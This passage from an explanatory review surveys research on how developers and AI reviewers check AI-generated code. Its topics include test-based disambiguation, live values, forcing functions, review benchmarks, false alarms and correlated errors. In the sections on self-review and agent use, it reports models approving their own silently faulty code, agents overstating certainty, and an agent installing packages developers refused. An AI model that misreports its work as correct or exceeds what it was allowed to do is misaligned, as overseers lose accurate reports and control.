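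6. The developer sees the remaining candidates, along with the approved tests.

TiCoder ranks the tests by counting how many code candidates pass and how many fail each one, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means an even split, and a score of 0 means the candidates all pass or all fail.

Suppose the model writes two versions of the discount function, which differ by one character:

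```
return today < code.last_day     # candidate A
return today <= code.last_day    # candidate B
```

The model also proposes three tests for a discount code whose last day is May 31:

| Proposed test | Candidate A | Candidate B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is valid on May 1 | Pass | Pass | 0 / 2 = 0 |
| The code is valid on May 31 | Fail | Pass | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| The code is valid on June 30 | Fail | Fail | 0 / 2 = 0 |

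TiCoder shows the developer the second test. If the developer answers "yes", it removes candidate A, and if they answer "no", it removes candidate B. The developer doesn't have to read either program or think of the last day on their own. They can also keep the test if they approve it, and use it to check later changes to the function.

TiCoder looks for disagreements between candidates, so it is least useful for an error that they all share. In the example, both candidates crash on a staff code, which has no last day. TiCoder leaves crashes out of its count, so a test with a staff code would score 0 and the developer would probably never see it. The last-day test would also score 0 if every candidate used the wrong comparison.

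Fifteen programmers tried the approach on three short Python tasks. For each task, they had to say which, if any, of up to five AI-generated programs was correct. They used a different version of the tool for each task: one with no tests, one in which they approved or rejected two tests, and one in which they supplied the correct output for two tests.

| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
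|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |

The gain from approving or rejecting tests was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the smaller gain from supplying outputs was not. Both versions significantly reduced reported load. Differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

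Part of the gain came from participants having fewer programs to judge, because correct answers about the tests let the tool remove one or two of the five. This helps developers, but it doesn't show that participants became better at examining the remaining programs.

People can also accept a wrong test, which moves the risk of automation bias from the code to the test. This is serious because a wrong answer about a test discards every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Some people might therefore have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. On another task, however, all participants rejected two tests with wrong outputs, so they weren't approving everything.

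Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answered correctly. One answer raised the share of problems that GPT-4 solved with its first-choice program from 67 to 82 percent on one benchmark. They call such results an upper bound because real users make mistakes. Newer models also start from a higher base. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which argues for this approach in the age of agents, still relies on the 15-person experiment. It calls the participants professional developers, although nine were academics.

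### Showing what the code does

Running code is an easy way to check it only if the developer can see clearly what happens inside it. For *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that shows this automatically. The developer asks for code, looks through five suggestions and presses a button to preview one. Boxes beside the code then show the value of each variable at each line, and update whenever the developer edits the code or previews another suggestion.

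Eight participants used this editor with live values, and nine used the same editor with an ordinary "Run" button. Most were students. One task was to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a string and, in a tie, to choose the pair that came first in the alphabet. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly. Three of the nine people without live values submitted a wrong program without noticing, while none of the eight with live values did. Five of those eight noticed the tie when they saw two pairs with the same count.

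One of the three who missed the error had chosen a suggestion partly for its comments. According to the opening comment, the program resolved ties alphabetically, but the code did not.

On a second task, filling in and summarizing a table of data, three people without live values ran out of time before they had finished judging the suggestions. As on the first task, nobody with live values failed. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206 for each). Counting people instead of tasks makes the result look stronger, since five of the nine people without live values failed at least once and none of the eight with them did. But that count combines missed errors with slow work, and the researchers did not plan it. Their conclusion that live values prevent overreliance is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

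The live values reduced reported effort on the data task but not on the letter task. On the data task, people who had them also spent about 14 percent of their time looking at the suggestions, compared with 30 percent for people without them. That saves time if the displayed values reveal the problem. For the discount function, the boxes would show a wrong result only if the developer had set the date to a code's last day. Live programming makes each input easier to check, and TiCoder helps developers choose the input.

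People who can't read code need a different kind of check. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets them state what an application should do by pointing at parts of its screen. In one example, an agent adds a promotional-code feature to a shopping site. The customer clicks "Apply" and sees "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. A FlowCheck user can select the button and the total, and specify that clicking the button must change the total. The tool then searches the code for any path on which the total stays unchanged.

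FlowCheck caught all 30 faults the researchers planted in four applications, with no false alarms. The best language model caught 26. Each planted fault broke a rule already written in FlowCheck's language, so the test measured how well the tool enforces rules, not whether users think of the right ones. The researchers had earlier found 23 failures in applications built by AI, and their rules could fully express only 11.

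Developers can also make checking easier without a new tool by giving an agent less to do at once. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes an experienced developer who gave an agent a detailed prompt but told it to "do just step 1". Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily review the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. Smaller steps should make errors easier to trace, but these observations can't show whether smaller steps led the developers to miss fewer defects.

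### Pointing to the code most likely to be wrong

A developer with limited time could check more effectively if the tool marked the most doubtful lines. A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a symbol, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest way to mark doubtful code is to highlight the low-probability tokens in the editor.

But improbable code is often correct. A model naming the discount function might choose `is_valid`, `check_code` or `still_active`, so each name has a fairly low probability even though all are fine. The model might also give a wrong "<" a high probability because many similar functions use that operator. The tool would then highlight the harmless name and miss the wrong comparison. Developers would rather know which tokens will need to change, which depends on the purpose of the code as well as on what usually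 comes next.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting tokens likely to need editing. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each repaired three faulty programs from Codex, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, with up to ten minutes for each program. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

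| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People finished significantly faster when highlights marked likely edits than when they marked improbable code. The advantage over having no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066). Reported mental load didn't differ significantly, and neither did the number of tests passed, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of highlight led to more correct code.

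Highlights on likely edits directed attention. Participants changed 65 percent of the tokens highlighted this way, but only 47 percent of the same tokens without highlights. Highlights on improbable tokens hardly affected how often participants changed them. One participant ignored these highlights because there were so many that they became "noise".

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose what to highlight by asking nine other programmers to repair the same faulty programs, with six working on each, and marking the tokens that at least four of the six changed. These highlights were close to an answer key, which a developer with new code would not have, so the experiment shows what very good highlights might achieve. Some of the errors were also crude, such as keywords that don't exist in Python, and current models seldom make them.

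Even good highlights may encourage omission errors, because unmarked code can look safe. In one program, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass all the tests but left an unusual case broken. Three of the nine people with that highlight missed the case, about the same proportion as in the other two groups. Those three submitted their code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 for people who missed the case without highlights. The numbers are too small to tell whether the highlight made them stop looking.

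*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tries to locate errors in generated code using predictions instead of known answers. It pairs faulty generated programs with the smallest repairs that fix them, then estimates how likely each line and token is to need changing. Reviewers of agents' work seem to want similar estimates. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study of changes that span several files, reviewers complained that agents present every part of a change as equally certain, which can force a reviewer to check all of it carefully.

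Newer tools for agents direct developers' attention at a larger scale. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a live map of the project beside the agent's chat window. Each box on the map stands for something the software does, such as detecting duplicate payments. A box blinks while the agent works on that part, and the boxes for changed parts stay marked until the developer's next request.

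Sixteen developers made three successive changes to a project, half with the map and half with only the chat. Everyone completed every task, and the two groups scored similarly on the main measure of how well they understood the project. Those with the map better understood how the project's parts were related. They also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and less trust in the agent. Lower trust might lead to more careful checking, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped anyone find a defect.

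*Rasoi* (2026) describes a related tool that shows how an agent has changed the structure of a codebase. Twelve people used it in their own work for a week and answered a daily question about the experience. Everyone had the tool, so their answers can show how it fits into real work but not whether it helped them catch more problems.

### Making developers think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person reason about it. The method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the example of requiring a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

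In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three forcing functions for AI-assisted decisions with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation and with no AI. One forcing function made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the experiment had 199 participants, and some benefited more than others.

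The method may work less well when forming an independent answer takes much effort. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a reference document, then write a correct reply. Forcing functions did not reduce the harm from relying on the AI. Participants found it too much effort to write their own reply first, and when they didn't have to, they used more of the AI's text. The researchers suggest forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. With code, developers would then not be prompted to check for silent defects that the model had written with high confidence.

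Programming has the same difficulty, since a developer who must write the function first has little use for an assistant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests the smaller step of asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results, or to give an evidence-based reason before they accept a risky change. A developer checking the discount function might have to predict its result on a discount code's last valid day before the tool runs it.

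Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested forced steps of this kind on programming students. They built seven versions of an assistant and compared them with one that only showed the code and an explanation. In one version, students retyped the code line by line. In another, they put scrambled lines in order. In a third, they traced the code with a sample input and predicted the values of its variables. In a fourth, called Lead-and-Reveal, they had to say what each step of the solution should do before they saw the matching code.

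The first experiment, with 82 students, found that predicting values and Lead-and-Reveal gave the best balance between learning and annoyance. In the second, 42 students judged their own ability more accurately with Lead-and-Reveal than with the plain assistant or predicting values, with no increase in mental load. But the researchers measured how well students could write similar code without AI, not whether they noticed errors in the assistant's code.

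Another approach is to train people on deliberate mistakes. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) changed an assistant used in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Whenever the assistant produced a correct program, the system tried to replace the program with a version that ran but contained a small bug. In 2,636 sessions, 917 students practiced finding and fixing these bugs and errors caused by their own unclear requests.

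Students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted, and more often rewrote their request when the request had caused the problem. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed when the bug was planted. Some later said they had become more careful about verifying code. But the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and failed tests showed them when the code was wrong. The study had no group without planted bugs, so it can't show whether practice with them helps students notice errors that tests miss.

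### Settling the questions before the agent writes the code

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of these ideas with a current coding agent. In Aporia, developers answer yes-or-no questions like TiCoder's, but about whole features rather than single functions, and before any code exists.

The developer enters a goal, and Aporia shows five questions at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. If the goal is to add discount codes, an agent might raise the question "Should a code work on its last day?" Each answer goes into a list of decisions that the developer can edit, and Aporia writes a group of tests for each decision. When the list is ready, the agent writes the feature and runs the tests. The developer can then use the list as a checklist.

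Unlike TiCoder, Aporia doesn't need candidate programs that behave differently. It could ask whether codes without a last day are always valid, even if every program the agent might write would crash on them. But it helps only if it asks the right question, and four participants found some of its questions irrelevant.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professional engineers, added features to a system for managing academic conferences. Each used Aporia for one feature and Claude Code for another, both running the same model. Afterwards, without access to the code, they described the rules it followed, such as who could see a paper's reviewers. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

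On average, 4.7 percent of the rules people described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 percent after using Claude Code. Each person described about 11 rules, so there was roughly one false belief for every two people who used Aporia and a little more than one for each person who used Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that users unconnected to a paper could "see nothing", but those users could open the PDF.

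A developer with a false belief of this kind has missed a silent defect, so this result comes closer to measuring detection than the other studies of agents do. It is still not a direct measure, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many of them developers found. Aporia may also have reduced false beliefs by making the agent's code match the developer's wishes more often, rather than by improving the developer's checking.

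Participants made about three times as many active decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and nine of the 14 said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. Reported mental load did not differ significantly between the tools. With Claude Code, several people began to doubt their design only when the researchers asked them to describe it, and one admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Participants rated Aporia's tests least useful, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for its list of decisions. The experiment can't separate the effect of Aporia's questions from that of the list or the tests.

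Each task with Aporia lasted 25 minutes, which is too short for people to tire of its questions. A developer who faces them every day may start to answer "yes" without reading, as many users do with permission prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forced step can improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It also warns against adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline, because reviewers may then have less time to think about the most serious cases.

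## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

AI reviewers can take over the checking of small, low-risk changes, but not yet of changes where a missed bug would do serious harm. In a large test published in October 2026, the best agent found 72 percent of known bugs. Adding a person or a second AI model may help less than expected, because people who read an AI review tend to focus on the code it flags, and different models often make the same mistakes.

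### How an AI reviewer works

When a developer opens a pull request, the review tool gives a language model the changed lines, usually with the title and description. Early tools did little more than this. A review agent can also search the rest of the project, open related files, look through the history and run code. It lists the problems it finds, and the tool posts them as comments.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did during such reviews. The agents spent about 75 percent of their steps reading and searching, and 8 percent running code. An agent reviewing the discount function could find staff codes by searching the project for codes without a last day. But it could not determine that a code should still work on its last day without access to the shop's terms.

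OpenAI's Codex agent includes a reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped the model catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. The developers also let the reviewer miss some bugs so that false alarms would not drive users away. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs:

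value of a comment = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 60 percent chance of being right saves an average of 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. One with a 20 percent chance wastes an average of 10 minutes (12 − 10 − 12 = −10), so the tool should leave it out.

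A reviewer designed this way doesn't report doubtful problems, so code that gets no comments may still be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start "treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety".

If an AI reviewer misses a bug, the harm depends on whether a person still reads the change and decides whether to merge it. The tool has replaced that person if a change can be merged as soon as the tool finds nothing wrong. Teams can drift from using an AI reviewer as support to using it as a replacement without deciding to. If a developer reads only the lines with AI comments, the tool has in effect replaced that developer for the rest of the code.

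### How many bugs do review agents find?

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had discovered the other half later. For each bug, the researchers restored the project to its earlier state and had an agent review the change that introduced the bug, without telling the agent there was one. The agent ranked its findings by severity, and three language models then judged whether any of the top five described the known bug.

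The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs. It found 79.6 percent of those that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those discovered after merging. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7 percent, so models newer than Opus 5 may well do better.

The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Each task has one known bug, but the best agent reported about six findings per review. The other findings could be real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes.

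Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50 percent of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent. The researchers took half the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those discovered later, so the 50 percent doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1 percent is all of the first half plus the 64.2 percent of the second half that the agent caught, which assumes that people would catch the same bugs if they also had an AI review to read.

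Agents did up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 tasks from one large company's private code. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described what the code was supposed to do.

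Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can drop human review only for "narrowly scoped, low-consequence" changes. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. The benchmark supports their caution about serious changes, but it doesn't test whether teams can safely drop human review of small ones.

Meta already lets software approve some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. A typical candidate is a change that removes unused code. A language model reviews the change, which must also pass eligibility rules, a separate risk prediction and automated tests. RADAR can also block a source of automated changes that has caused incidents.

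Developers had to undo RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These figures suggest that Meta can pick out many changes that need little review. They don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it accepts only changes that look safe.

### False alarms

The share of bugs a reviewer finds means little unless we also know how often it flags correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met the written requirements. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the largest set of tasks.

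| What the prompt asked for | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 74.1% | 0% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation and a fix if needed | 87.9% | Close to 0% |

All five models rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the simple question, on all three sets of tasks, and GPT-4o had the largest increase. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which may have suggested that there was something to fix. In 48 percent of their explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an example of the code failing. In another 14 percent, they relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, and in 13 percent, on a supposed boundary error, such as "before" where the code needed "on or before". A developer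 who followed advice about a supposed boundary error could introduce the last-day error into a correct discount function.

These are mostly older models, and some of their objections may have been reasonable because the requirements were vague. A newer experiment also suggests that vague requirements limit AI reviewers. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra review short functions that had already passed their supplied tests. Some had defects that only a hidden set of tests revealed. One review caught 10.7 percent of the defective functions. Eight reviews combined caught 30 percent, but also flagged 16 percent of the correct ones. According to a later classification by two AI models, most of the defects that Dong's first three groups of reviewers missed involved behavior the requirements didn't specify.

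If those rates held for 100 changes, ten of which had silent defects, eight readings would catch three of the defects and raise about 14 false alarms. Dong's 30 percent is far below the benchmark's 72 percent partly because every defect in Dong's study had already survived a round of testing, while the benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually found.

Too many false alarms can lead developers to ignore real problems. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that early versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent of those from people. These rates don't show how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong.

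### When a person starts from the AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor issues people found, but not the number of serious ones. The 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed small programs containing planted problems, from confusing structure to logic errors. Yang and colleagues and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* both cite this experiment.

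Each developer reviewed programs under up to three conditions. They worked without an AI review, started from a ChatGPT review that they could edit, or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
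| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89 percent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of AI review made the developers who used it more confident.

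ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very few. Developers without an AI review found about half of the problems. If those who started from ChatGPT's reviews had also found half of the 58 percent that ChatGPT missed, their total would have been about 71 percent instead of 50.

The gap looks like automation bias, specifically omission errors. A developer may see no comment on a line and assume the line is fine instead of checking it. An AI review can also cause commission errors, if a developer accepts a false alarm and changes correct code.

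The 71 percent figure is based on the assumption that ChatGPT and the developers would find different problems. If ChatGPT mostly found obvious ones that the developers would have caught anyway, starting from its review may have done little harm. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. The shift in attention is clearer, since developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the places it had marked.

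Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own. That way the person searches all the code, and the AI tool can still add what they missed, though this saves even less time.

### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

Suppose a program has 100 defects and two reviewers each miss 20 of them. How many get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones:

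share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

| How often the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 20%, if the reviewers are independent | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% |
| 60%, if their misses overlap | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% |
| 100%, if they miss the same defects | 0.20 × 1.00 = 20% |

In the last case, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first had missed.

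A model is unlikely to be an independent reviewer of its own code. If it wrote "before" in the discount function because it took "last day" to mean the day a discount code stops working, it will probably interpret the request the same way when it reviews the function. Starting a new conversation hides the earlier reasoning but doesn't change the model's training. The model may still catch slips that it wouldn't make twice.

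In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), Reddy, Lolla and Sanku had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in the old version and 2.5 in the new one, so a converted program can run without an error but return different results. The models introduced 262 silent changes of this kind into programs chosen because they were prone to them. When asked to review their own conversions, the models approved 83 of the 262 (32 percent). About half the models caught all their own errors, while one approved all of its own. That model sometimes explained correctly how division had changed and then concluded that the program behaved as before.

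Many models also failed on the same programs, so switching models does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. That figure does not measure how often two reviewers miss the same bug, so it cannot be used in the formula above.

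Using a different model as the reviewer can make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Who wrote the code | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
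|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own code, and Claude improved it slightly more. But on 13 problems, Claude's solution worked and the version Codex reviewed did not, while the reverse happened on only three. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

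In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Song excluded one set of reviews because its records might not have been raw model output, and could not verify the other records from the original model.

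An independent check may be easier to get from a different method, such as testing, than from another model. A test that the developer has approved can fail even if every model that reviews the code labels it correct.

### Trusting another tool's assurance

A second reviewer that sees the first one's conclusions may lose some of its independence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with 916 functions that had security flaws and the repaired version of each. They gave AI auditors notes that appeared to come from a static analyzer, a program that checks code without running it. Some notes contained false assurances, such as a claim that a function checked the size of its input when it did not. Others contained false alarms, such as a claim that a repaired function lacked a check it had.

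False assurances reduced the share of real flaws the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. A false alarm gives the model something specific to look for in the code, while an assurance suggests it need not look. Liu and Gao compare this to automation bias in people.

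Telling the models to be more skeptical did not reliably help. A separate step that checked each note against the code before the audit improved one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The auditors saw each function on its own, so the effect could differ for agents that can search a whole project.

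The result matters for teams that chain several tools. If an AI reviewer is told that a security scan found nothing, it may examine the code less closely. A person who then sees two clean reports may believe that two tools checked the code independently.

### Agents that review their own code at work

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, VentureBeat). The survey included 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work.

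When agent-written pull requests on public GitHub get an AI review, it usually comes from the product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests written by agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of those cases, or 84 percent. A product can use different models for writing and reviewing, so the same model may not have done both jobs in every case. People may have reviewed many of these changes too.

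In the LeadDev survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, though 58 percent said they understand a change's intent but not every detail. Seventy-four percent said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Checking those flags can prevent needless changes caused by false alarms, but it doesn't catch bugs the AI reviewer missed.

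## How much human checking should a team require?

A team should require a human check when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking. For a small change that is easy to undo, a quick test may be enough. Changes that affect payments or customer data need other safeguards as well as careful review, because reviewers miss many defects. Researchers have tested few of the policies companies use to decide how much review a change gets. Press reports link several failures in 2025 and 2026 to AI coding tools, but none establishes that careless review of generated code caused them.

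### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost when:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious defect, and q is the chance that the check finds the defect if there is one. L is the loss the team avoids by finding it now instead of later, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose 2 percent of changes at the online shop contain a serious defect. A reviewer finds 40 percent of these defects, each defect found saves $5,000, and each review costs $30 of the reviewer's time. (All the figures for the shop are invented.) A review saves 0.02 × 0.40 × $5,000 = $40 on average, which is more than the $30 it costs, so it is worthwhile.

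| Kind of change | p | q | L | Average saving | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 2% | 40% | $5,000 | $40 | $30 | Yes |
| Ordinary change from a more reliable tool | 0.5% | 40% | $5,000 | $10 | $30 | No |
| Payment code from the more reliable tool | 0.5% | 40% | $50,000 | $100 | $30 | Yes |

With the more reliable tool, a review pays for itself only if a defect would cost more than $15,000.

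A cheaper check may still be worthwhile when a full review would cost more than it saves. If the reviewer's time costs $75 an hour, $30 pays for 24 minutes of review, and a five-minute test of the riskiest input would cost about $6. If that test found 30 percent of the serious defects, it would save an average of $7.50 on an ordinary change from the more reliable tool, slightly more than it costs.

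Each extra reviewer has fewer defects left to find. If the first reviewer catches 40 percent of the defects, the share of changes with a serious defect falls from 2 to 1.2 percent. A second reviewer who catches 40 percent of the rest saves an average of $24 but costs another $30. The saving is smaller if both reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

### What the rule leaves out

A review that finds no bugs can still be useful. The reviewer may learn that staff discount codes never expire, which makes the next change to that function easier to check. The shop also gains a second person who can repair the function when its author is away. If the team drops every review that doesn't catch enough bugs to justify the time spent, it may gradually lose the knowledge that makes reviews effective.

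The rule also averages in a disaster like any other cost. Suppose one change in a million would cost the shop $50 million and put it out of business. A review that catches 40 percent of such defects saves an average of $20 per change, so it fails the test if it costs $30. But a shop that makes 10,000 changes a year has about a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, and its owners might reasonably pay more than the average loss to reduce that chance. They might do better to spend the money on limiting the damage, since the review would miss 60 percent of these defects.

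A company that counts only its own losses will check generated code too little when some of the loss falls on other people. If an attacker steals customers' addresses from a shop, the shop's accounts will show the legal fees and lost sales but not most of the harm to the customers.

The hardest number to estimate is usually p, the share of changes in which the tool produces a serious defect. Suppose a team doesn't know whether p is 2 percent or 0.5 percent, and a reviewer who catches 40 percent of serious defects checks 100 changes. The reviewer would find none about 45 percent of the time at the higher rate and 82 percent of the time at the lower one. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is still about a 35 percent chance after 100 clean reviews that the higher one is right. That is too much uncertainty to justify dropping the reviews.

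A team that stops reviewing some changes also stops learning how many defects they contain. It can keep learning by reviewing a random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip and recording which defects turn up later.

### Policies that teams use

Many teams have no agreed way to make these decisions. *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 831 software engineers and operations staff. Ninety-seven percent used AI coding assistants, but only 30 percent said their use was fully governed, and a quarter had no defined policy. Ninety percent of the fully governed teams reported a major gain in efficiency, compared with 44 percent of the rest. The policies may not explain this gap, because well-run teams may be more likely both to write policies and to get good results from their tools. The comparison also concerns efficiency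 rather than defects, and the survey's sponsor, Black Duck, sells software security products.

The policies below affect different parts of the cost rule.

| Policy | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | Spend time where p or L is high | Meta's records, with no comparison of similar changes |
| Limits on change size | Raise q | An experiment on file order, but no test of a limit |
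| Named owners | Raise q | Mixed results from experiments outside programming |
| Senior sign-off | Raise q, at a higher c | Skilled people find more defects, but no test of sign-off |
| Staged release | Lower L | No direct test in the research described here |
| Easy reversal | Lower L | Individual incidents |

Meta's RADAR system is an example of review based on risk. Adams and colleagues describe how it handles changes that people write. RADAR first checks whether a change can go into the product immediately and be reviewed by a human afterwards. It then applies stricter criteria to determine whether the change can skip human review altogether. By default, only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest predicted risk can skip it. Some code is not eligible, including open-source code and code subject to a US law on financial reporting. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

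The 5 percent threshold ranks changes by risk relative to one another, so in a project where most changes are dangerous, even the safest 5 percent might deserve a review. A team that copies the threshold would need to find out how often its own low-risk changes fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends giving agents more authority over one kind of action at a time, without counting success at one kind as evidence about another. By that standard, a hundred good documentation changes would not justify letting an agent change the payment code without review.

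Limiting the size of each change could help, because the code review experiment without AI suggested that reviewers' attention fades. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code to read, and it can hide an error that appears only when the parts work together. A limit probably works best if a reviewer can test each part separately.

Naming an owner for each change prevents the author and the reviewer from each assuming the other has checked it. But naming an owner does little if that person cannot stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks it.

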